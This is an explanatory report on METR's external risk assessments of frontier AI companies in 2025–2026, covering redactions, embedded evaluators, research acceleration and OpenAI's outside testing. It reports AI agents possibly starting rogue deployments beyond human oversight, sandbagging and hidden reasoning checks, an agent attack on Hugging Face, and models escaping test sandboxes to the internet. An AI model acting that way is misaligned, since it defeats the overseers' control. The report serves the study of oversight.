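METR used this material to study AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside the four companies. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks to judge what agents could do. One of the tasks was to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also drew on public documents and on incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

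METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

METR had more in-depth evidence about Anthropic than about the other three developers. An Anthropic employee had separately started a project in which a METR researcher worked inside the company, and METR used some of the findings in its assessment. METR hoped to arrange similar projects at other companies.

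### What the companies could remove

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four companies a draft as notice and told them it was not asking for their approval. It corrected small errors and added some information in response to their comments.

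In its announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that the companies "had no editorial control". This is accurate for the wording and the conclusions, and none of the four had the veto over the public report that Anthropic held over most of METR's 2026 reviews. But each company could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. If a company had removed its most embarrassing incident, METR could still have written any conclusion it liked, but it could not have shown readers one of its reasons.

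METR tried to deal with this through a short redaction summary statement at the top of the report. In it, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Without such a notice, readers could not tell whether a company had removed a trade secret or the main evidence against it.

The statement still depends on METR's judgment, because METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a standard it acknowledged was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, but METR did not think these losses important enough to list individually. The published evidence is therefore probably a little weaker than what METR had in private, but these omissions do not suggest that METR was hiding evidence against its conclusions.

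There is some reason to trust METR's statement, because METR has since published a much less reassuring one. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing. But a statement that discloses no problems covers only METR's own conclusions, so the report may not contain the facts needed to tell which of the four companies monitored its agents worst.

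### The silent exit

METR also let companies leave the pilot without any public announcement, at any point and for any reason, until they approved the use of their non-public information in the report. METR disclosed this option when it published the report. The option still makes the list of participants much less informative, because readers can see which companies finished but cannot tell how many started.

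xAI has given METR free access to models for other work, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it is not among the four developers assessed. METR may never have invited it to join the pilot, or xAI may have declined. The terms would also have allowed xAI to join and then leave after seeing METR's findings. There is no evidence that xAI or any other developer did this, but that means little because the terms allowed a developer to leave without anyone finding out.

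Suppose that six developers start such an exercise and METR finds serious problems at three of them. If those three each have a 50% chance of leaving and the other three each have a 10% chance, an average of 1.5 companies with serious problems and 2.7 without would finish. Companies with serious problems would then make up about 36% of the published list, compared with 50% of those that started. These numbers are invented, but the published list will, on average, look better than the full group whenever companies with worse results are more likely to leave.

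The option to leave matters more for generalising to the whole industry than for judging the four companies themselves, since all of them stayed. Staying does not prove that a company had good results, because a company that could anonymise its worst facts and share the blame with three others might have had little to lose. For the same reason, fewer companies may have wanted to leave.

The option to leave could have influenced the work even if no company used it. If a company left, METR would presumably lose the right to use its information, and a report on "the industry" would cover one fewer developer. METR therefore had a reason to keep each company comfortable until that company had approved its disclosures. Nobody outside would have noticed a company leaving, unlike in METR's two spring reviews of Anthropic's reports, which METR had announced at the start.

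METR had a practical reason to offer the option. It was asking competitors to share their best models and confidential information in a process with no established template, and some might have refused if leaving would have caused a scandal. A future assessment could keep most of this protection and tell readers more by publishing how many companies began, but not which ones left. Announcing the participants at the start would tell the public more, but might deter a hesitant company.

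### The cost of good relations

METR was open about another source of pressure. In a footnote to its summary, it explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies and that this had affected the pilot. It gave the silent exit as one example. It also described three effects on its judgment while the work was under way:

- **Redactions.** METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to a redaction, so it let some pass that it might otherwise have contested.
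- **Unflattering claims.** In some cases it left out a criticism that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- **Comparisons.** It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

The second of these is partly good practice, since a careful author should leave out claims that the evidence does not support. But METR linked these omissions to its relationships with the companies. If it held flattering claims to a lower standard, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence were true. METR did not say how many criticisms it had dropped.

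Avoiding comparisons between the companies has a larger drawback. A finding about all four together puts little pressure on the worst of them, because each can assume or imply that the problem lies with the others. Customers cannot use it to choose a supplier, and a government cannot use it to decide which company to inspect first. But the companies compete for the same customers and staff, and they might have shared much less if METR had planned to rank them.

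The admission helps readers decide how much to discount the report, because they know which conclusions the pressure favored. The companies had no obvious reason to want a finding that their agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, so a wish to please them does not explain that part. The reassuring part, that the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, deserves more suspicion. But METR wrote that it stood by all its conclusions despite these pressures, and the omissions it described did not concern its core assessment.

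It is harder to know how large the distortion was, because readers have only METR's word that the missing criticisms were minor, and an organisation that wants to keep its access may not be the best judge of that. A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The pressure comes from METR's need for access, not from fees. METR had also asked donors to fund industry-wide assessments, which it could hardly carry out without the companies' cooperation.

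Personal connections add to the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges appreciates the candour but thinks METR understates the problem, since an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair objection to calling METR independent in the way an auditor is. It does not show that METR got the risk wrong, and an evaluator with no such ties might have struggled to get four rival companies to take part.

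METR's candour does not remove any of these pressures, but it lets critics identify them, and Gyges's case rests partly on what METR chose to reveal. A less scrupulous evaluator could have accepted the same terms and omitted the same criticisms without disclosing either, and its report would have looked more independent. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

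### Starting from the outsider's question

METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report 11 days before the joint report. The two documents show that an external review depends heavily on who initiates it.

| | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | The joint assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the threat?** | Anthropic | METR |
| **What was the main evidence?** | Anthropic's report, usually with further answers or material | METR's own tests, internal information from four companies and public sources |
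| **Which models did it cover?** | Those Anthropic analysed in its report | Each company's most capable internal models at the time |
| **What could a company block?** | In most of the 2026 reviews, the whole text | Non-public facts about itself |

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's report, so they could not investigate any threat it left out. In the joint assessment, METR could decide what it needed to know, run tests and ask each company for information. It could also cover companies that had not written a comparable argument for review.

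Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a broader reason for working this way in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. In her view, outsiders can do more good by investigating those questions and producing new evidence than by checking the claims companies choose to make.

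Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust only their honesty and not their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Openness would also make it easier to recognise good evaluators and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. The pilot only partly met this standard, because readers had to rely on METR's judgment about which redactions and criticisms mattered.

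A review tests a company's specific written claims, such as the miscounted results of Anthropic's staff survey, and the company can then correct them in public. An outsider's own assessment also loses this advantage. In the joint assessment, much of what the companies told METR stayed private, and METR relied partly on their statements about how they had trained their models. If one of those statements was wrong and METR did not notice, a knowledgeable employee or outside researcher might never have had the chance to correct it.

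The joint assessment was better timed in that it covered the companies' best internal models as well as those already on sale. METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was imminent, and considers this much more promising for studying misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. But because the assessment was not tied to a particular release, METR had no pending decision to support or oppose.

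The findings also became dated quickly, because METR published them about nine weeks after the access period ended and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the assessment it published on 5 November covered only Anthropic.

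## Evaluators working inside Anthropic in autumn 2026

METR started its assessment of Anthropic on 12 August 2026, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working as embedded evaluators. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

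METR had tried something similar on a small scale. In a project published in March and listed in METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The autumn arrangement is broader and has no announced end date.

### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

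In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it wants embedded evaluators to be able to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to staff. This access would let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

A disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why having evaluators inside the company could matter. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on its conversations with contractors, which numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public version of Claude could not have discovered this, but someone inside the company might have by asking which conversations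 the filters covered.

METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In the spring, Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews altogether. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publicly share material that malicious actors could use or commercially sensitive material, such as details of computing power and training.

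The commercial category is likely to cause more disputes, because readers can hardly judge how much AI is speeding up a company's research without details of its computing power and training. They can usually judge its safeguards without instructions for a dangerous experiment.

Anthropic also takes a security risk by letting outsiders in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having the evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment presumably reduces this risk, but it also gives the company control of the machines they use.

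### Three evaluators against Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert at assessing frontier models and to understand how tests can mislead. It also wants them to be independent, with no equity in the company they evaluate and no financial or operational dependence on it. The rule for reviewers of Risk Reports is looser, excluding only teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

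METR clearly has the expertise. It has tested frontier models since 2023 and has found errors in Anthropic's risk reports that the company's own staff missed. It takes no money from Anthropic, but its operational independence is more doubtful because it uses free access to Anthropic's models and could not do its inside work without the company's consent.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is another evaluator. It is better suited to questions about weapons and filters than to those about misaligned models. Neither SecureBio nor Anthropic appears to have published details of any financial ties between them, so outsiders cannot tell whether SecureBio meets the independence criterion.

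Accenture, a consultancy, fits that criterion least well. Anthropic announced their partnership on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the work, which includes red-teaming, assessing models' alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but Faculty's evaluation team could come to depend on Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that frightened those customers could hurt that business.

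Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but says that no settled system for either exists. There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until someone else sets them, Anthropic decides whether an evaluator meets its criteria. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the external reviewers of Risk Reports, but it is unclear whether that power extends to embedded evaluators.

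On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, Accenture would score 2 out of 3 for independence, the grade for an outside firm paid by the company it audits. METR does better on payment but does not reach 3, because Anthropic chose it and METR has no enforceable right of access.

Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked in July. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatability is hard to achieve in embedded work, because another team cannot easily repeat a private interview or check a conclusion drawn from confidential records the way it can rerun a benchmark.

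### METR's money, principles and conflicts of interest

METR's supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This funding should make it easier for METR to turn down a company's terms. METR could presumably pay for more of its own model use if a developer withdrew free access, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's internal records.

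METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This matters because Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers do not cover a reviewing organisation's donors. METR's summary of its rule does not mention outside investors in AI companies, a group that has grown since Anthropic sold shares to the public.

In October 2026 METR set out its approach to projects with AI companies that the public might rely on. METR proposes to investigate three subjects at each developer:

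- **Alignment.** METR would analyse incidents inside the company, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
- **Control.** It would analyse whether the company's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration.** It would analyse how much automation is speeding up the growth of the models' capabilities.

METR also wants to keep publishing redaction summaries, so that readers can tell when a developer has removed something important, even if they can't see what it was.

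METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest. It applied this rule in autumn 2026 because one member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

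The ban on holding equity was sensible, but conflicts of interest will recur. Anthropic would often like to hire the people best able to assess its research, and the ban doesn't remove the incentive of a possible future salary.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, addressed the last of the three subjects. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of those models' capabilities.

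Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite benchmark score designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive Anthropic models and found that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

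The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depended on which models METR included and how it assumed task difficulty was distributed. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
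|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Lowest result under other assumptions | 1.1 |
| Highest result under other assumptions | 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The best models are also approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

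In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better versions of themselves), Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic making a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressing at the old rate. Access to unreleased internal models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Recent internal releases also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

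METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this without the company's help.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress alone does not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

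The interviews illustrate the difficulty. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere. Large gains in personal productivity can therefore come with much smaller gains for the company.

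METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers reported "signs of life", early indications that it might soon. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. Full automation might be closer than it appeared, so the true acceleration could be higher. Anthropic might also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

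### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given its own estimate in its Risk Report of 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July. It wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was less confident of this estimate than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

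Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

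The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had admitted to growing doubt. But Anthropic could have written the same sentence if its estimate had been 1.3, so readers of the public report could not tell whether the company was far from a doubling or close to one. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty, since METR would have accepted anything from about 1.3 to 3.

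The factor of two matters because doubling the speed of AI progress is one way to cross the policy's threshold for automated research. Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline. In its August statement, Anthropic compared its research progress with what it would have achieved without AI. For its headline estimate, METR compared the present rate of progress with the past rate. Suppose the rate has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI is multiplying Anthropic's speed by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If the rate had risen to 3 instead, the same share would give 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1.

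METR could therefore be right that Anthropic's speed had doubled even if Anthropic was right that AI had not doubled it. But the policy's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause, so METR's comparison fits it more closely. In July, Anthropic added an exception for cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, but this exception would not apply if METR's estimate is correct.

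In its review of the August report, METR judged that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe even though they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes severe, and models that speed up human researchers are less dangerous than models that can replace them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's official judgment was more cautious and concerned the models of mid-July, whereas the assessment ran until the end of October.

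### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of its best evidence. METR reported that the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not always describe clearly what was missing, because some descriptions would have revealed the sensitive information.

METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The effect on readers was roughly this:

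| Subject | What METR published | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The overall estimate and the analysis of benchmark scores | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's share of the acceleration | A rough overall figure of 80% | Figures for individual stages of training |
| Limits on further acceleration | The conclusion that METR had seen nothing that would prevent it | Details of the bottlenecks |
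| Future models | Staff's remarks about "signs of life" | Forecasts |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

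Anthropic's argument for the redactions is serious, particularly for anyone who fears a race. If the company has learned which obstacles slow AI research and how to remove them, publishing the details could cause the acceleration that METR was trying to measure. But almost any good evidence about what speeds up research would help someone who wanted to speed it up, so the same argument could justify removing nearly everything that matters. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

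Commentators mostly agreed on how important the missing material was, but they had to guess what it showed. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to make. He may be right, since METR based its conclusions on more than the benchmarks. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. The redacted evidence might therefore support METR's estimate without settling the question.

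Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He also wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. A subpoena would let officials check METR's reasoning without showing it to Anthropic's rivals.

Anthropic also narrowed the investigation itself. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

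The assessment is an imperfect guide to how the October terms will work. METR had started nine weeks before Anthropic announced them, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, which sounds like a narrower power. METR's next publication from inside the company should show whether it is narrower in practice.

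### The comparison with bank supervisors

Critics doubt that METR has the independence, staff or authority to hold Anthropic to account. American bank supervisors also place examiners inside the largest banks, but those banks have to let the examiners see their records, and the supervisors can order them to change their conduct. Anthropic invited METR in and could decline its requests. Press accounts of the October terms describe a right to publish, but no power to delay a model or demand a document.

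When Anthropic called off the check on computing power, METR could only tell the public, whereas a bank could not call off an examination of its loans halfway through.

One advantage METR has over a bank examiner, whose findings usually stay confidential, is that it can tell the public when it disagrees with Anthropic. Customers, investors and legislators can then respond, which puts pressure on a company that presents itself as unusually careful. This pressure works badly when the decisive evidence is secret, because Anthropic can dispute METR's judgment and readers cannot check who is right.

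METR has never claimed to be an auditor or to provide meaningful oversight, so some of this criticism applies better to anyone who treats its presence as a substitute for supervision. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

The objection about staff is partly about numbers. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. In November Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and six evaluators cannot follow everything that so many people do. They can choose one important subject and study it closely, as METR did with acceleration. But that project occupied the team for most of the autumn, and METR also wants to investigate alignment and control. Accenture has the money to provide many more evaluators, but Anthropic would be paying them.

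On independence, defenders can point out that METR did not find what its staff had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR also criticised the wording of Anthropic's public report and disclosed how much evidence was missing, although it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

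However, Anthropic had little reason to resist the main finding. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, and an outside estimate of a twofold acceleration supports that argument. A better test of METR's independence would be a finding that embarrassed the company, for instance that it had given safety work too little of its computing power.

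The authority to compel an answer would also help with timing. METR's judgment about the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. Brinsa argues that oversight must happen during this interval if it is to happen at all. Embedded evaluators can see a problem much sooner than outsiders, but under the announced terms they can warn only the company until METR has written its report and Anthropic has checked it for secrets.

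## OpenAI's outside evaluators and the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI has let outsiders test unreleased models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work: laboratories test a model with their own methods, reviewers critique how OpenAI ran its tests, and specialists such as biologists try a model and answer surveys about it. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though METR declines. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

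In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, including its technical contact for METR. The dispute that followed was partly about how employees may communicate with outside evaluators.

### METR's tests from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR tried a new approach. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", questions designed to reveal whether METR's test results might be misleading, and used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR wrote in a progress report that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the results. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators more access than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor modestly improved successors were likely to automate AI research or survive on their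 own outside human control.

METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for a programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them.

METR's testing took two weeks. On 12 November OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version being tested, so METR collected its main results after that date. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR had examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it left that question out this time, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper cooperation from the company.

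OpenAI shared more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), raw chains of thought and information about internal incidents. METR concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, placing the model below the lower High threshold. METR neither confirms nor disputes this in its published summary.

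### What METR could publish

METR's publication terms changed much less than its access. The notes on independence in its November 2025 and June 2026 reports are almost identical. Both times, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material. OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions, which METR disclosed for GPT-5.6 Sol, already applied in November 2025.

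The only visible change is small. In November, METR could freely publish findings that depended only on "access" that had since become public. The June wording replaced "access" with "information". METR did not explain the change, which may have had no practical effect.

The GPT-5 report went through a similar review. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts: some details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

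OpenAI's published sample contract terms are stricter than METR's informal understanding. An evaluator needs written approval to publish anything, and OpenAI says it reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work, everything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the contract itself. These are illustrative excerpts, so METR's contract may differ. Under such terms, an evaluator that found a serious danger three weeks before a release could warn OpenAI but would need its permission to warn anyone else.

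### The gpt-oss review

In summer 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify. Once it was released, OpenAI would not be able to withdraw it or stop people from training it to be more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a version of the model to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further in biology or hacking to find out whether it could reach the High capability level.

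Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave them a draft paper, non-public details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers.

OpenAI also required that the recommendations concern better tests for catastrophic risks and that it be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

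The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can correct errors in laboratory procedures. METR thought ProtocolQA especially important in deciding whether a model had reached the High level, because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on the company's three other biology tests.

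| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are reliable | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, reran the models and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures |
| Train the biology version on material more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
| Separate refusals from failures | Reported refusals before and after the extra training |
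| Publish clear criteria for the High level | Described its general approach but did not publish the thresholds |
| Let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best | Declined, because it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly | Declined, because this would have left a major gap |
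| Measure how far the open model could help where closed models refuse | Declined, because closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks in the tests |

OpenAI does not say which reviewer made each of the three urgent recommendations it declined. Keeping ProtocolQA may have made it easier to conclude that gpt-oss was below High, since models still did worse than experts on that test. Results on the new test partly ease this concern, because gpt-oss also scored below the threshold there, which OpenAI set at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores.

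OpenAI listed METR's recommendation about the criteria for the High level as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed. This may explain why OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted while METR's table adds up to eight. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether OpenAI had kept to them.

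The one material change OpenAI required to METR's account of the review concerned this disagreement. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to describe how OpenAI responded to the recommendation. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR kept its conclusion, but its account now includes less of the evidence for it.

METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the company's leadership on releases. The SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by OpenAI's researchers, says the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

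The advice on gpt-oss is the clearest known case of outsiders advising a developer before an important decision. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports all came after customers had begun using the models. The gpt-oss advice improved the evidence, but nothing public suggests that it changed the SAG's conclusion. OpenAI has not explained how much weight the SAG gave to the recommendations it declined.

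OpenAI published a summary of the advice and its responses with the model on 5 August. METR's own account followed eleven weeks later.

The reviewers did not examine every part of the case for release. SecureBio tested the biology version separately and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison, but worse than o3. OpenAI then ran its own comparison with two newer open models. It used the results to argue that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, an argument that SecureBio's test alone would have supported less well.

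### Government testing

OpenAI treats its work with the British and American government institutes as separate from the assessments it commissions. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026 but ran short of time.

A government can influence a release more directly. In June the US government asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

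Outside testing can also create risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations in which a badly configured test environment let models reach the public internet. It promised to review its approach to such evaluations.

### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

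OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its policies. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it did not say what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

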